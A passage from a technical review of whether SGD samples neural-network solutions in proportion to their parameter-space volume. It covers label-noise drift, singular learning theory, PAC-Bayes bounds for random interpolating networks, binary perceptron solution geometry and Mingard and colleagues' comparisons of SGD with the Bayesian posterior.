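The limit may not be unique as the noise goes to zero, because the quantity that the stationary distribution minimises can then have several minimisers. Liang and colleagues therefore describe every function that could arise as a limit, but do not prove that there is only one. Their result about directions also assumes that the stationary distributions converge.

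### Labels that stay noisy

Noise has a lasting effect on the two-weight model if it persists at zero loss. Suppose each step draws a new target, 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the average is still 1. On the hyperbola ab = 1, the residual r is always +1 or −1. Each step still multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²r², but r² now stays near 1 instead of falling to zero. With η = 0.1, each step removes about 1% of the imbalance, so the imbalance halves in about 69 steps. A run that begins near (2.06, 0.49), where the imbalance is 4, passes close to (1.55, 0.64) after one halving and (1.27, 0.79) after two. It then fluctuates around the balanced solution, close to (1, 1).

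The balanced solution is also the flattest. On the hyperbola, the curvature of the loss across the valley is a² + b², which falls from about 4.5 to 2 along this path. So the noise moves the run towards a flatter solution, even though the average loss is equally low everywhere on the curve.

If the target is always 1, the residual shrinks quickly, so the drift soon stops. Starting from (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the imbalance falls only from 4 to about 3.94 before training ends.

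Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) derive the same multiplier for general batch losses in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*. Let g be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product ab. They show that, with this product held fixed, the imbalance converges to zero if η²E[g⁴] < 2E[g²], where E denotes the average over batches. Holding the product fixed is an approximation that relies on the product settling long before the imbalance does, since the product changes at a rate proportional to η and the imbalance at a rate proportional to η². At an interpolating solution with clean labels, g is zero for every batch, so the condition fails.

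They also replace ab with another formula in two weights to make the noise drive the model's coefficients towards −1 and +1. In their experiments, this worked about as well as an explicit penalty they had tuned for the same purpose. The bias from the noise therefore depends heavily on how the weights enter the model.

Three papers extend the label-noise result to general networks. In 2020, Blanc and colleagues showed that, near zero loss, label noise acts like an added penalty on the sum of |∇f_w(x_i)|² over the training examples. On the zero-loss set, this sum equals the total curvature of the loss, summed over all directions. In 2021, Damian, Ma and Lee proved that SGD with label noise converges to an approximate stationary point of the loss plus a flatness penalty. In 2022, Li, Wang and Arora found that, in the limit of small learning rates η, a run first reaches the zero-loss set and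 then, over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², moves along it in the direction that reduces the total curvature. These results require noise that persists at zero loss, but they don't require weight decay or infinite width.

In a diagonal linear network, this drift changes the function the network computes. In the earlier example, with coefficients β_i = u_i² − v_i² and the single training example x = (1, 2), y = 5, small initial weights led to coefficients near (0, 2.5), where v₁ and v₂ are close to zero. A noisy step there with residual r multiplies u₁ by 1 − 2ηr and u₂ by 1 − 4ηr. To second order in η, each step multiplies the ratio u₁²/u₂ by 1 + 4η²r², whatever the sign of r, so the first coefficient slowly replaces the second. The run ends near (5, 0), where the total curvature is 20, compared with 40 at (0, 2.5). With η = 0.01 and residuals of about 1, this takes roughly 20,000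 steps.

Volume-weighted sampling gives a different result here. If the prior also has a small spread, the sampling puts nearly all its probability on the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, which lie near (0, 2.5). A preference for flat solutions therefore differs from a preference for solutions that fill more of the parameter space, though researchers often treat them as the same.

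### The volume around a solution

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, measures flatness by volume instead of curvature. Let V(c) be the prior volume of the weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's loss by at most c. As c goes to zero,

V(c) ~ c^λ,

up to a constant and possibly a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss curves upward in all N directions, each direction allows a width proportional to √c, so the volume is proportional to c^(N/2) and λ = N/2. A perfectly flat direction adds nothing to λ, and a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds only ¼. When c falls by a factor of 10,000, the width in an ordinary direction falls by a factor of 100, but the width in a fourth-power direction falls by only 10.

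A solution is degenerate if it has such unusually flat directions. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain how the posterior favours degenerate solutions. With n training examples and an average loss of L at the solution, the posterior probability of the region around it is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) n^(−λ), where λ is smaller for more degenerate solutions. With 10,000 examples, if two regions have the same loss but their values of λ differ by 2, the more degenerate region receives about 10⁸ times as much probability, apart from constant factors.

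The balance can also change as data accumulate. If the more degenerate region has a loss that is higher by 0.01, then by the same formula the posterior favours that region up to about 1,460 examples and the better-fitting region beyond that. Here n is the number of examples, not training steps. The formula describes how a Bayesian posterior divides its probability, and SGD may or may not divide its runs in the same way.

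### Comparing SGD with the posterior

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that the SGD distribution differs from the posterior in a predictable way. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate regions are wide pores that slow the spread of the weights. Within a region where λ is constant, the model's stationary density is proportional to exp(−L/D), so D acts as a temperature. D depends on λ, on how fast SGD spreads and on a length scale ξ that the analyst chooses. To recover the posterior, one tempers the SGD density (raises it to a power that depends on D) and multiplies by the prior.

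To test this, they trained a large number of identical small networks by SGD on the "moons" data, a toy task of separating two interlocking half-circles of points. They approximated the posterior with SGLD, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared what share of each method's solutions fell in each cluster. SGD put too much weight on one cluster and tended to find solutions with low λ. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, its shares nearly matched those of SGLD, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where zero means the distributions are identical.

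The match is weaker evidence than it looks from that number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by comparing their theoretical SGD distribution with the observed one, so some of the agreement comes from fitting ξ. SGLD may also not have run long enough to reach the posterior. The theory assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, but doesn't require added noise or infinite width. Before the correction, the experiment is evidence against exact volume-weighted sampling.

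Cullen and colleagues looked for movement between regions during a single run by studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later, often abruptly. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units, each squaring its input, to add modulo 53, with a small amount of weight decay. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. This fits a move from a region where the networks memorise to a more degenerate one where they generalise.

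Their formulas alone do not establish that ordering. For this network, they give a λ of at most 27,136 for memorising solutions and 80,896 for typical generalising solutions. These values are not directly comparable because the first formula holds the hidden weights fixed. The second formula would also overstate λ for a trained network that uses only some of its hidden units in distinct ways. The evidence for the ordering is therefore the measured curve, and Cullen and colleagues say they do not analyse the dynamics of SGD directly.

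After the networks generalised, λ kept falling, but the total curvature, the other measure of flatness, began to rise. Cullen and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which may simplify the network while increasing the curvature in the directions that still matter.

In one small model, Adam, a widely used variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, also found the solution that a posterior predicts. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model draw on earlier words, to copy the previous token in a sequence. They calculated the attention pattern with the highest posterior probability for each amount of data. For standard softmax attention, this pattern jumps from uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. Networks trained with Adam and networks sampled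 with SGLD both switched to copying at the predicted number of sequences.

The calculation assumes a very large internal dimension, and its link to ordinary training assumes weight decay. In the large-scale limit, the posterior concentrates on essentially one pattern, so the experiment tests whether training finds the most probable answer, not whether it reproduces a spread over several. For each amount of data, Lavie and colleagues trained several networks with Adam and reported only those that reached the global minimum. All the networks with softmax attention reached it, but those with a simpler linear version could get stuck elsewhere.

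### Weights that do not settle

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* that large networks may not reach a point at the end of training, though much of this theory treats the end as a point or a steady state. They trained ResNet101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on the ImageNet photographs. Whenever the learning rate stayed constant for a while, the training loss levelled off, but the gradient of the full loss stayed about the same size instead of shrinking to zero. The gradient persisted even when they trained for 300 epochs at a constant rate, and smaller learning rates gave larger gradients. A language model, Transformer-XL, behaved the same way.

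A large learning rate can also keep the weights moving, even without batch noise. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient descent without noise on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. With a learning rate of 0.01 it converged, but with 0.04 it kept jumping among a few points, although the average loss over time was steady. They propose that in large-scale training, too, the distribution of the weights converges while the weights keep moving. In such a run, the final weights depend partly on when training stops.

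Not all networks behave like this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset, the gradient could reach zero. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also found large differences in how far weights travel late in training. They kept training small language models that had already converged and fitted the distance the weights travelled to a power of time, with exponents between 0.32 and 0.49. With those exponents, doubling the training time increases the distance by 25–40%. For two ResNet image classifiers the exponent was only 0.004, so doubling the time increases the distance by about 0.3%.

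## Proofs about solutions drawn at random

Theory does not establish that SGD samples solutions in proportion to their volume, but we can still ask how well such samples would generalise. Guess and Check produces them by drawing random weights until a draw fits every training example. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise mainly because good solutions fill most of the low-loss parameter space. If so, networks found by Guess and Check should generalise about as well as trained networks.

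Let p be the probability that random weights compute the target function, meaning the rule that produced the labels. The target then turns up after about 1/p draws, so Guess and Check usually stops by then. In effect it picks from a list of about 1/p functions that was complete before the data arrived, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of new inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). The list therefore contains about e^(−εn)/p such functions that fit by luck, and this number drops below one when ε exceeds

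ln(1/p) / n.

This is roughly the error to expect from a random interpolating solution. If p = 10⁻³⁰ and n = 10,000, the error is 69/10,000, or about 0.7%. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can generalise from few examples if p is not too small.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a version for a single draw. With the same p and n, the error is below 0.8% with probability at least 95%. They also bound the share of the interpolating volume occupied by solutions that generalise badly. In this example, solutions with an error of 2% or more almost always fill less than a billionth of that volume. SGD could find these solutions a million times more often than volume-weighted sampling would and still find them in fewer than one run in a thousand. Good generalisation therefore does not require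 exact volume-weighted sampling, but the theorem does not limit how far SGD can depart from it.

These results belong to PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of networks drawn from a distribution in terms of that distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior. The theory assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs, and that the prior does not depend on the training data. Among distributions over networks that fit the data, volume-weighted sampling has the smallest divergence, ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the prior probability of fitting the training set S, so it has the strongest error bound. If SGD samples differently, its bound is weaker, though its actual error may be lower.

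### Narrow teachers

The bound is useful only if p is not too small, and Buzaglo and colleagues show when this holds. They assume a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels and a wider "student" network has to learn them. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

Suppose the teacher and student networks each have 100 inputs, one hidden layer and no bias terms, and Q = 4. The teacher has 5 hidden units and the student has 1,000. The student computes the teacher's function if five of its units copy the teacher's units and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero, whatever their incoming weights are. Only 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights need to be fixed, so p is at least 4⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ and ln(1/p) is at most about 2,080. About 42,000 examples are then enough for an expected error of 5%. A bound that counted all 101,000 of the student's weights would require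 2.8 million examples.

Simple functions get this advantage because many weight settings produce them. Buzaglo and colleagues compare the student to a computer program written as a string of fixed length, where the computer ignores everything after the first "END". A 10-bit program, including its "END", accounts for at least one in 2¹⁰ of all strings, however long the strings are. If each program could be written as only one string, short programs would lose this advantage.

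Extra width still increases the number of examples needed. With 2,000 hidden units instead of 1,000, the student in the example needs about 69,000 examples. Each surplus unit adds more to this number in deeper networks, because every copied unit in the next layer must have a zero weight on it. A scaling factor on every unit can reduce the increase, since setting that factor and the unit's bias to zero switches the unit off, however many copied units the next layer has.

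Nobody knows whether narrow teachers exist for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of two image classifiers on ImageNet. The teacher could have at most about 241,000 parameters for ResNet18, which has an error of 30%, and about 159,000 for ResNet50, which has an error of 25%. A network of that size would have to label every image correctly, and standard training might not find it even if it existed.

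For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, as long as the examples lie at least a minimum angle from the teacher's boundaries. With normally distributed inputs, this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights. They also sampled diagonal linear networks from a normal prior, on a task where only one coefficient is non-zero. The samples generalised much better than plain linear regression only when the networks were deep, and using two or three layers helped little.

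### Noisy labels

If some training labels are wrong, a network that fits them all has to memorise the errors. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that random interpolating solutions still generalise to a degree. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the input. On new examples with equally noisy labels, a perfect predictor has an error of 10%, and a random interpolating network has an error of about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The network therefore departs from the true rule on about 10% of new inputs, the same rate as in its training labels. If the labelling errors can depend on the input in any way, the network's error is bounded by 28%.

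The 28% comes from counting the information that the training examples contribute to the choice of network. Let e be the network's expected error on new examples. The network is right on every training example but is right on a new one only with probability 1 − e, so each training example must have contributed at least log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits. The total over all training examples cannot exceed the average of log₂(1/P(S)), so an upper limit on that average gives an upper limit on e.

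To get this limit, Harel and colleagues construct a network that fits the noisy data. One part copies the teacher, another records which labels are wrong, and two final layers combine their outputs. Recording the errors takes about 0.47 bits per example when 10% of labels are wrong. A random draw therefore fits n examples with probability at least about 2^(−0.47n), which gives e ≤ 1 − 2^(−0.47), or about 28%.

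The theorem covers networks with binary inputs, binary weights and at least 16 layers. Each hidden layer must be wider than n^(3/4), where n is the number of examples. For a million examples, that is about 32,000 units. But the guarantee is informative only if the total number of units is well below n.

Harel and colleagues note that the error for independent noise resembles what earlier experiments found in trained networks. This resemblance is weak evidence that training samples solutions by volume, because the smallest network that fits the data has the same error in their theorem, and copying the label of the nearest training example also roughly doubles the best possible error.

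### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that solutions drawn at random can also fail to generalize. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In the simplest case, rank one, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. The model represents the matrix as a product of d weight matrices of width k, optionally with an activation function between them. It is trained on the measurements and tested on how well it predicts combinations of entries that the measurements leave undetermined.

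Suppose the matrix is 2 × 2 and we know three entries: 4 and 2 in the first row, and 2 at the start of the second. If the matrix has rank one, the missing entry must be 1. In a random product of two very wide matrices, each entry is a sum of many small random terms. At the standard initialisation scale, the four entries approach independent normal variables with mean zero. The fourth entry therefore has the same distribution among draws that match the three known entries as among all other draws, so fitting the data gives no information about it.

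The width theorem makes this general for activation functions with σ(−t) = −σ(t), such as the identity and tanh, when the number of layers and the permitted training error are fixed. As the width grows, the probability that a draw that fits the training data generalises approaches the probability for a draw that ignores the data. With normally distributed weights, the gap between the two probabilities is at most proportional to 1/√k. This is consistent with the narrow-teacher theorem, whose bound becomes useless if the student gets wider while the number of examples stays the same.

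Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues on gradient descent with two linear layers. The theorem applies when the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which is called the restricted isometry property. Gradient descent from small random weights then recovers the unknown matrix almost exactly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. In this setting, gradient descent is provably better than the random draws in the width theorem.

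However, the two procedures use random weights of different sizes. The random draws use the standard scale, while the gradient descent theorem requires an initial variance that shrinks at least as fast as k^(−13.5). At the standard scale, a very wide network would follow its linear approximation, as in the wide-network results above. Each gradient descent step would then only add multiples of the measurement matrices to the product. The part of the product that the measurements don't determine would keep its random initial value, so gradient descent would also do no better than chance.

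Conversely, if Guess and Check drew from the distribution of tiny weights that gradient descent starts from, almost all the draws that fit should be close to the solutions with the smallest weights. With two linear layers, these solutions minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, and minimising that sum is a standard way to recover low-rank matrices. Much of the difference between the two procedures therefore seems to come from the scale of the random weights. The theorem rules out good generalisation for volume-weighted sampling under the standard prior, but not under the distribution that gradient descent starts from.

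Increasing depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem by Alexander and colleagues covers linear networks with a rank-one target and measurements that satisfy the restricted isometry property. The prior is a normal distribution rescaled so that the product of the weight matrices always has norm 1. For a fixed width, the probability that a draw fitting the training data generalises badly is at most proportional to 1/d, where d is the depth.

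The proof relies on a product of many random matrices being close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If one direction grows 1.5 times as much as the next at every layer, it is about 3,300 times as large as the next after 20 layers. Nearly all draws from a deep prior are therefore close to rank one. Under the restricted isometry property, two such matrices that agree on the measurements must be close to each other. The theorem covers only rank-one targets, and the prior already makes matrices like these likely.

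Alexander and colleagues tested both effects on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, using eight random seeds per setting. In two-layer networks, the error of Guess and Check rose with width until it matched that of weights drawn without checking them against the data. In networks of width five, its error fell as they added layers, up to ten, and approached that of gradient descent. Gradient descent, again started from small weights, generalised well throughout with linear and tanh activations, but less well with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. With the ordinary ReLU, Guess and Check needed too many draws to be practical.

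### Algorithms that miss the typical solutions

In the binary perceptron, efficient algorithms find solutions that random draws from the solution set would almost never produce. This model is a single unit with n weights, each +1 or −1, that must give the right label for each of m random inputs, and the labels are usually random too. The ratio α = m/n is the constraint density, and for large n solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.83. Because every weight setting has the same prior probability, volume-weighted sampling means picking a solution uniformly at random.

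A related model, the symmetric binary perceptron, shows why such a pick is unusual. It requires each weighted sum, divided by √n, to lie between −κ and κ. With n = 10,000, m = 5,000 and κ = 1, flipping one weight moves every sum up or down by 0.02. In a typical solution, about 71 of the 5,000 sums lie within 0.02 of a limit, and a flip pushes about half of them over it. The chance that a given flip breaks no constraint is about 2⁻⁷¹, so almost certainly no other solution differs from this one in only a single weight. For this model, mathematicians have proved the stronger statement that almost every solution differs from all others in a number of weights proportional to n.

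If all of a solution's sums lie between −0.9 and 0.9, any five of its weights can flip without breaking a constraint, so it has many neighbours. Only about one solution in 10¹⁶⁸ is of this kind.

In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015), Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues found that practical algorithms reach such rare regions in the ordinary binary perceptron. Several simple methods solve the problem up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75, in time almost proportional to its size. From the solutions these methods find, one can reach distant solutions by flipping one weight at a time, with every step along the way also a solution. They also calculated that extremely dense clusters of solutions exist, although isolated solutions vastly outnumber those in the clusters. The calculation used the replica method from statistical physics, which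 is usually reliable but is not a proof.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that this happens at low constraint densities. In the symmetric model, they found a connected cluster that contains solutions differing in all n weights, though it holds only an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. Their algorithm finds a solution in such a cluster with high probability, in time proportional to n². It first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. In each later round, it picks the constraints whose sums are furthest from zero and sets the next block of weights by a majority vote among them, which pushes those sums back toward zero. The algorithm also works in the ordinary model, where researchers believe, but have not proved, that typical solutions are isolated.

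Other methods also seem unable to find typical solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves this limit for algorithms whose output changes little when the data change slightly. Such a change can destroy an isolated solution, leaving no other solution nearby. *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems* (2025) analyses a method that builds up a random sample step by step, and finds that it can never sample the binary perceptron's solutions uniformly.

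### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, algorithms can reach typical solutions, but SGD still finds different ones. In *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) study a perceptron whose weight vector has a fixed length but can point in any direction. Each weighted sum, suitably scaled, must exceed a negative threshold such as −0.5. They call this scaled sum the stability, and solutions with higher stabilities are more robust to changes in the weights.

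They compared the stabilities that three algorithms reach with those calculated for a uniform draw:

- Simulated annealing, a random search that gradually accepts fewer bad moves, found solutions close to typical ones when they ran it carefully.
- SGD on the cross-entropy loss, a standard loss for classification, found solutions with a higher average stability than typical ones.
- The classic perceptron algorithm, which corrects the weights after each mistake, found less robust solutions than typical ones when its learning rate was small.

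In the overparameterised regime, the shortest path on the sphere between two typical solutions crosses weight settings that break some constraints. The shortest path between two independent SGD solutions satisfies every constraint, so SGD consistently ends in a particular part of the solution space. This is direct evidence that SGD does not sample solutions in proportion to their volume in a model with continuous weights. It also shows that the choice of algorithm can shift the outcome in either direction.

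*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) summarises similar calculations for networks with one or two layers of continuous weights. Very wide minima exist in these networks, but they are rare compared with narrow ones.

### How far the perceptron results carry over

Isolation in the binary perceptron depends on discrete weights. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same pattern when each weight can take a few more values. In an overparameterised network with continuous weights, the solutions usually form a surface, so a solution is not isolated. The algorithms that solve the binary model also differ from ordinary SGD, which needs weights that can change gradually.

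Random labels contain no rule to learn, so they can't be used to measure generalisation. Baldassi and colleagues also studied labels produced by another binary perceptron. The solutions that algorithms found generalised better than typical ones, so departing from volume-weighted sampling helped in that case. They saw a similar effect in multilayer networks with about ten million binary weights, trained on images of handwritten digits. The trained networks had test errors as low as 1.25%, and a random walk from a trained network through other solutions reached ones that generalised worse.

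The perceptron also lacks the redundancy behind the narrow-teacher theorem. With an odd number of ±1 weights, every weight setting computes a different function, so a simple function cannot be more probable because many weight settings compute it. In a deep network, SGD could strongly prefer some weight settings over others and still reach each function about as often as random draws do. Neither the perceptron results nor the theorems on random draws show whether this happens in ordinary networks.

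## How often training finds each function, compared with random weights

To test directly whether SGD samples functions by volume, we can train the same network many thousands of times and record which function each run finds. If it does, the frequency of each function should match its frequency among random weights that fit the same data. A match is informative only if random weights favour some functions over others, which they do very strongly.

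### Random weights favour simple functions

Suppose a single unit has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "on" when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. The unit stays off for every input exactly when all seven weights are negative. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability 1/128. If each of the 128 outputs were instead chosen by a coin toss, they would all be "off" about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

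Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported a similar bias in deep networks in 2018. They drew random weights for a small network with seven binary inputs and found that the probability of a function falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the list of outputs, but no algorithm can compute it. K(f) is instead estimated with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as the list is read from left to right. A list that repeats 01 throughout has fewer patterns than an irregular list. Other complexity measures gave similar results.

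Information theory gives an upper bound of this form for a wide range of maps from parameters to outputs. The bound alone does not imply that a map is biased, because a map that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy it. In the abstract of the London Institute talk *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), Thomas Fink reports a proof that depth creates the bias in one exactly solvable layered model. The result applies to random parameters, not to training.

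A random network is biased towards simple functions, but there are fewer of them, as the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 are together 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

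### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias to see whether trained networks would generalise worse. They used networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, and varied σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights. When σ_w is large, tanh networks enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs.

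At σ_w = 1, random networks were about equally likely to compute functions of any level of complexity. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so few of them that most random networks computed complex functions. ReLU networks have no chaotic regime, and their bias toward simple functions barely changed with σ_w.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks from both kinds of start, using 1,000 random starts for each target function. They trained each network until it fitted 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested it on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks that started at σ_w = 8 made far more errors and typically found functions more complex than the target. Those that started at σ_w = 1 most often found a function simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both did poorly.

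They also predicted how complex the learned functions would be, without using any information about SGD. For each level of complexity, they took the five most accurate functions and averaged (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random training examples. They then multiplied this average by the prior probability of that level. The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks for both values of σ_w, three targets and several training set sizes.

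The initialisation determines both the prior and the starting point of SGD, so poorer generalisation at σ_w = 8 does not by itself show that the prior is responsible. In diagonal linear networks, for example, the scale of the initial weights determines which function training reaches, and conditioning the prior does not always reproduce this effect. The successful predictions are better evidence for the prior's role, but they concern only complexity, and two functions of equal complexity can disagree on many inputs.

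In the same paper, Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, which did worse on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 as σ_w or the number of layers increased. For images, they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images for which a small change to the pixels can change the network's label. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made random networks more complex by this measure. These systems were too large for the calculation that predicted the complexity of learned functions in the small networks.

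### Counting functions on handwritten digits

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compares training with the posterior one function at a time. In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They chose 10,000 training images and 100 test images from MNIST, and labelled each digit as even or odd.
2. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units from random weights, and stopped after the first epoch in which it labelled every training image correctly.
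3. They recorded the network's labels on the 100 test images. This list of 100 labels counts as the function.
4. They repeated this a million times with new random weights and counted how often each list appeared. Most of the other experiments used at least 10,000 runs, but a few used only about 2,000.

Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the posterior with the neural network Gaussian process, the infinite-width limit described earlier. They drew a million samples of its outputs on the test images, given the training labels, and used the sign of each output as its label.

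The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, although about 1.3 × 10³⁰ labellings of the 100 test images are possible. If all were equally likely, a million samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. The two samples shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. For the most frequent labellings, the two estimates typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

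Random weights that fit the training data generalise no worse than trained ones on this task, at least in the infinite-width limit, so good generalisation here does not require a bias from SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main reason overparameterised networks generalise.

They also added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that they divided into two classes, this made the most accurate labelling more likely both under the posterior and among networks trained with Adam. When they trained this architecture with squared error, a single labelling made up more than 99% of the samples from both the posterior and SGD, so on these 100 images volume-weighted sampling looks just like convergence to one endpoint.

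Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic argument, not a proof, that the agreement comes from the enormous differences in volume between functions. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which SGD reaches it. If one function fills 10²⁰ times as much parameter space as another, its basin is probably larger too, even if SGD distorts the sizes by a factor of a thousand. They point to a parallel in evolution, which tends to reach first the shapes that random RNA sequences fold into most often. Unlike the theory of Langevin dynamics, their argument doesn't require training to reach a stationary distribution, so it suits networks whose training stops as soon as they fit the data.

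Mingard and colleagues used a further approximation to estimate that the posterior probability of a labelling falls roughly exponentially with its number of errors, over many orders of magnitude. They could only conjecture that SGD behaves the same way, because a million runs are too few to measure the probability of a function that SGD finds, say, once in 10²⁰ runs.

### Where the frequencies differ

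The tangent-kernel formula, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in infinitely wide networks, matched SGD less well than the posterior did. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million labellings from the formula. Every labelling they found had also appeared in the samples from SGD and the posterior, but together they covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability and 77.5% of the posterior's. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps are the reason. The formula's mean test error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior, so methods with similar test errors can have different distributions over functions.

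The optimiser and its settings also affect how often training finds each function. This table gives results on MNIST with cross-entropy loss. The posterior is the same in every row because it depends only on the network, the initialisation and the data.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Mean test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% |
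| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

All four optimisers are variants of SGD. With squared-error loss, larger batches lowered the test error instead of raising it. Training Adam for 64 more epochs after it had fitted the data, with batches of 128, reduced its error from 2.20% to about 1.7% and brought its frequencies closer to the posterior. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because the posterior probabilities of different functions can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. But the choice of optimiser alone changes the error rate by a factor of 2.6, which matters in practice.

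The comparisons with cross-entropy loss are also less exact. They rely on expectation propagation, a method that tends to underestimate the posterior probabilities. To correct for this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied all the probabilities by a constant, which was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST but about 115,000 for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. These experiments therefore test the relative probabilities of functions much better than the absolute ones.

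With less training data, the match gets worse. When Mingard and colleagues trained on 1,000 images with Adagrad and squared error, functions that also appeared in the posterior sample made up only about 40% of Adagrad's probability. Some of this drop would occur even between two samples from the same distribution, because a wider spread includes more functions that appear only once or twice. Still, the methods agree most closely when the training set leaves few test images whose predicted labels could differ.

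When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, SGD and the posterior differed by more than sampling error can explain. The mean test error was 13.4% for SGD but 5.80% for the posterior. SGD found nearly all the functions that were likely under the posterior, but only 24.3% of its runs produced one of them. The other runs produced functions that did not appear in the posterior sample. The researchers attribute this to the weaker bias of the posterior when labels are noisy. The volumes of different functions are then more similar, so other influences on SGD matter more. Their explanation implies that volume predicts the results of training well only when a few functions are far more probable than the rest.

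### Agreement image by image

The methods agree on MNIST largely because they misclassify each image at similar rates. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is close to a product of 100 factors, one for each image. This means 100 error rates are enough to approximate the probability of any of the 10³⁰ labellings.

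For example, suppose a method always labels 95 of the images correctly and has error rates of 90%, 40%, 30%, 10% and 10% on the other five. It makes 1.8 errors on average. Only 2⁵ = 32 labellings are possible, and the most likely is about 2,500 times as probable as the least likely. Suppose a second method has error rates of 80%, 30%, 30%, 10% and 10% on the same five images. It makes 1.6 errors on average, and the two methods' probabilities for each labelling differ by less than a factor of 2.4.

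Similar error rates on five images are therefore enough to reproduce the main features of the MNIST result. The number of likely labellings is small because the images differ so much in difficulty. If each of the 100 images had the same 1.88% chance of an error, covering 90% of the probability would take about a million labellings.

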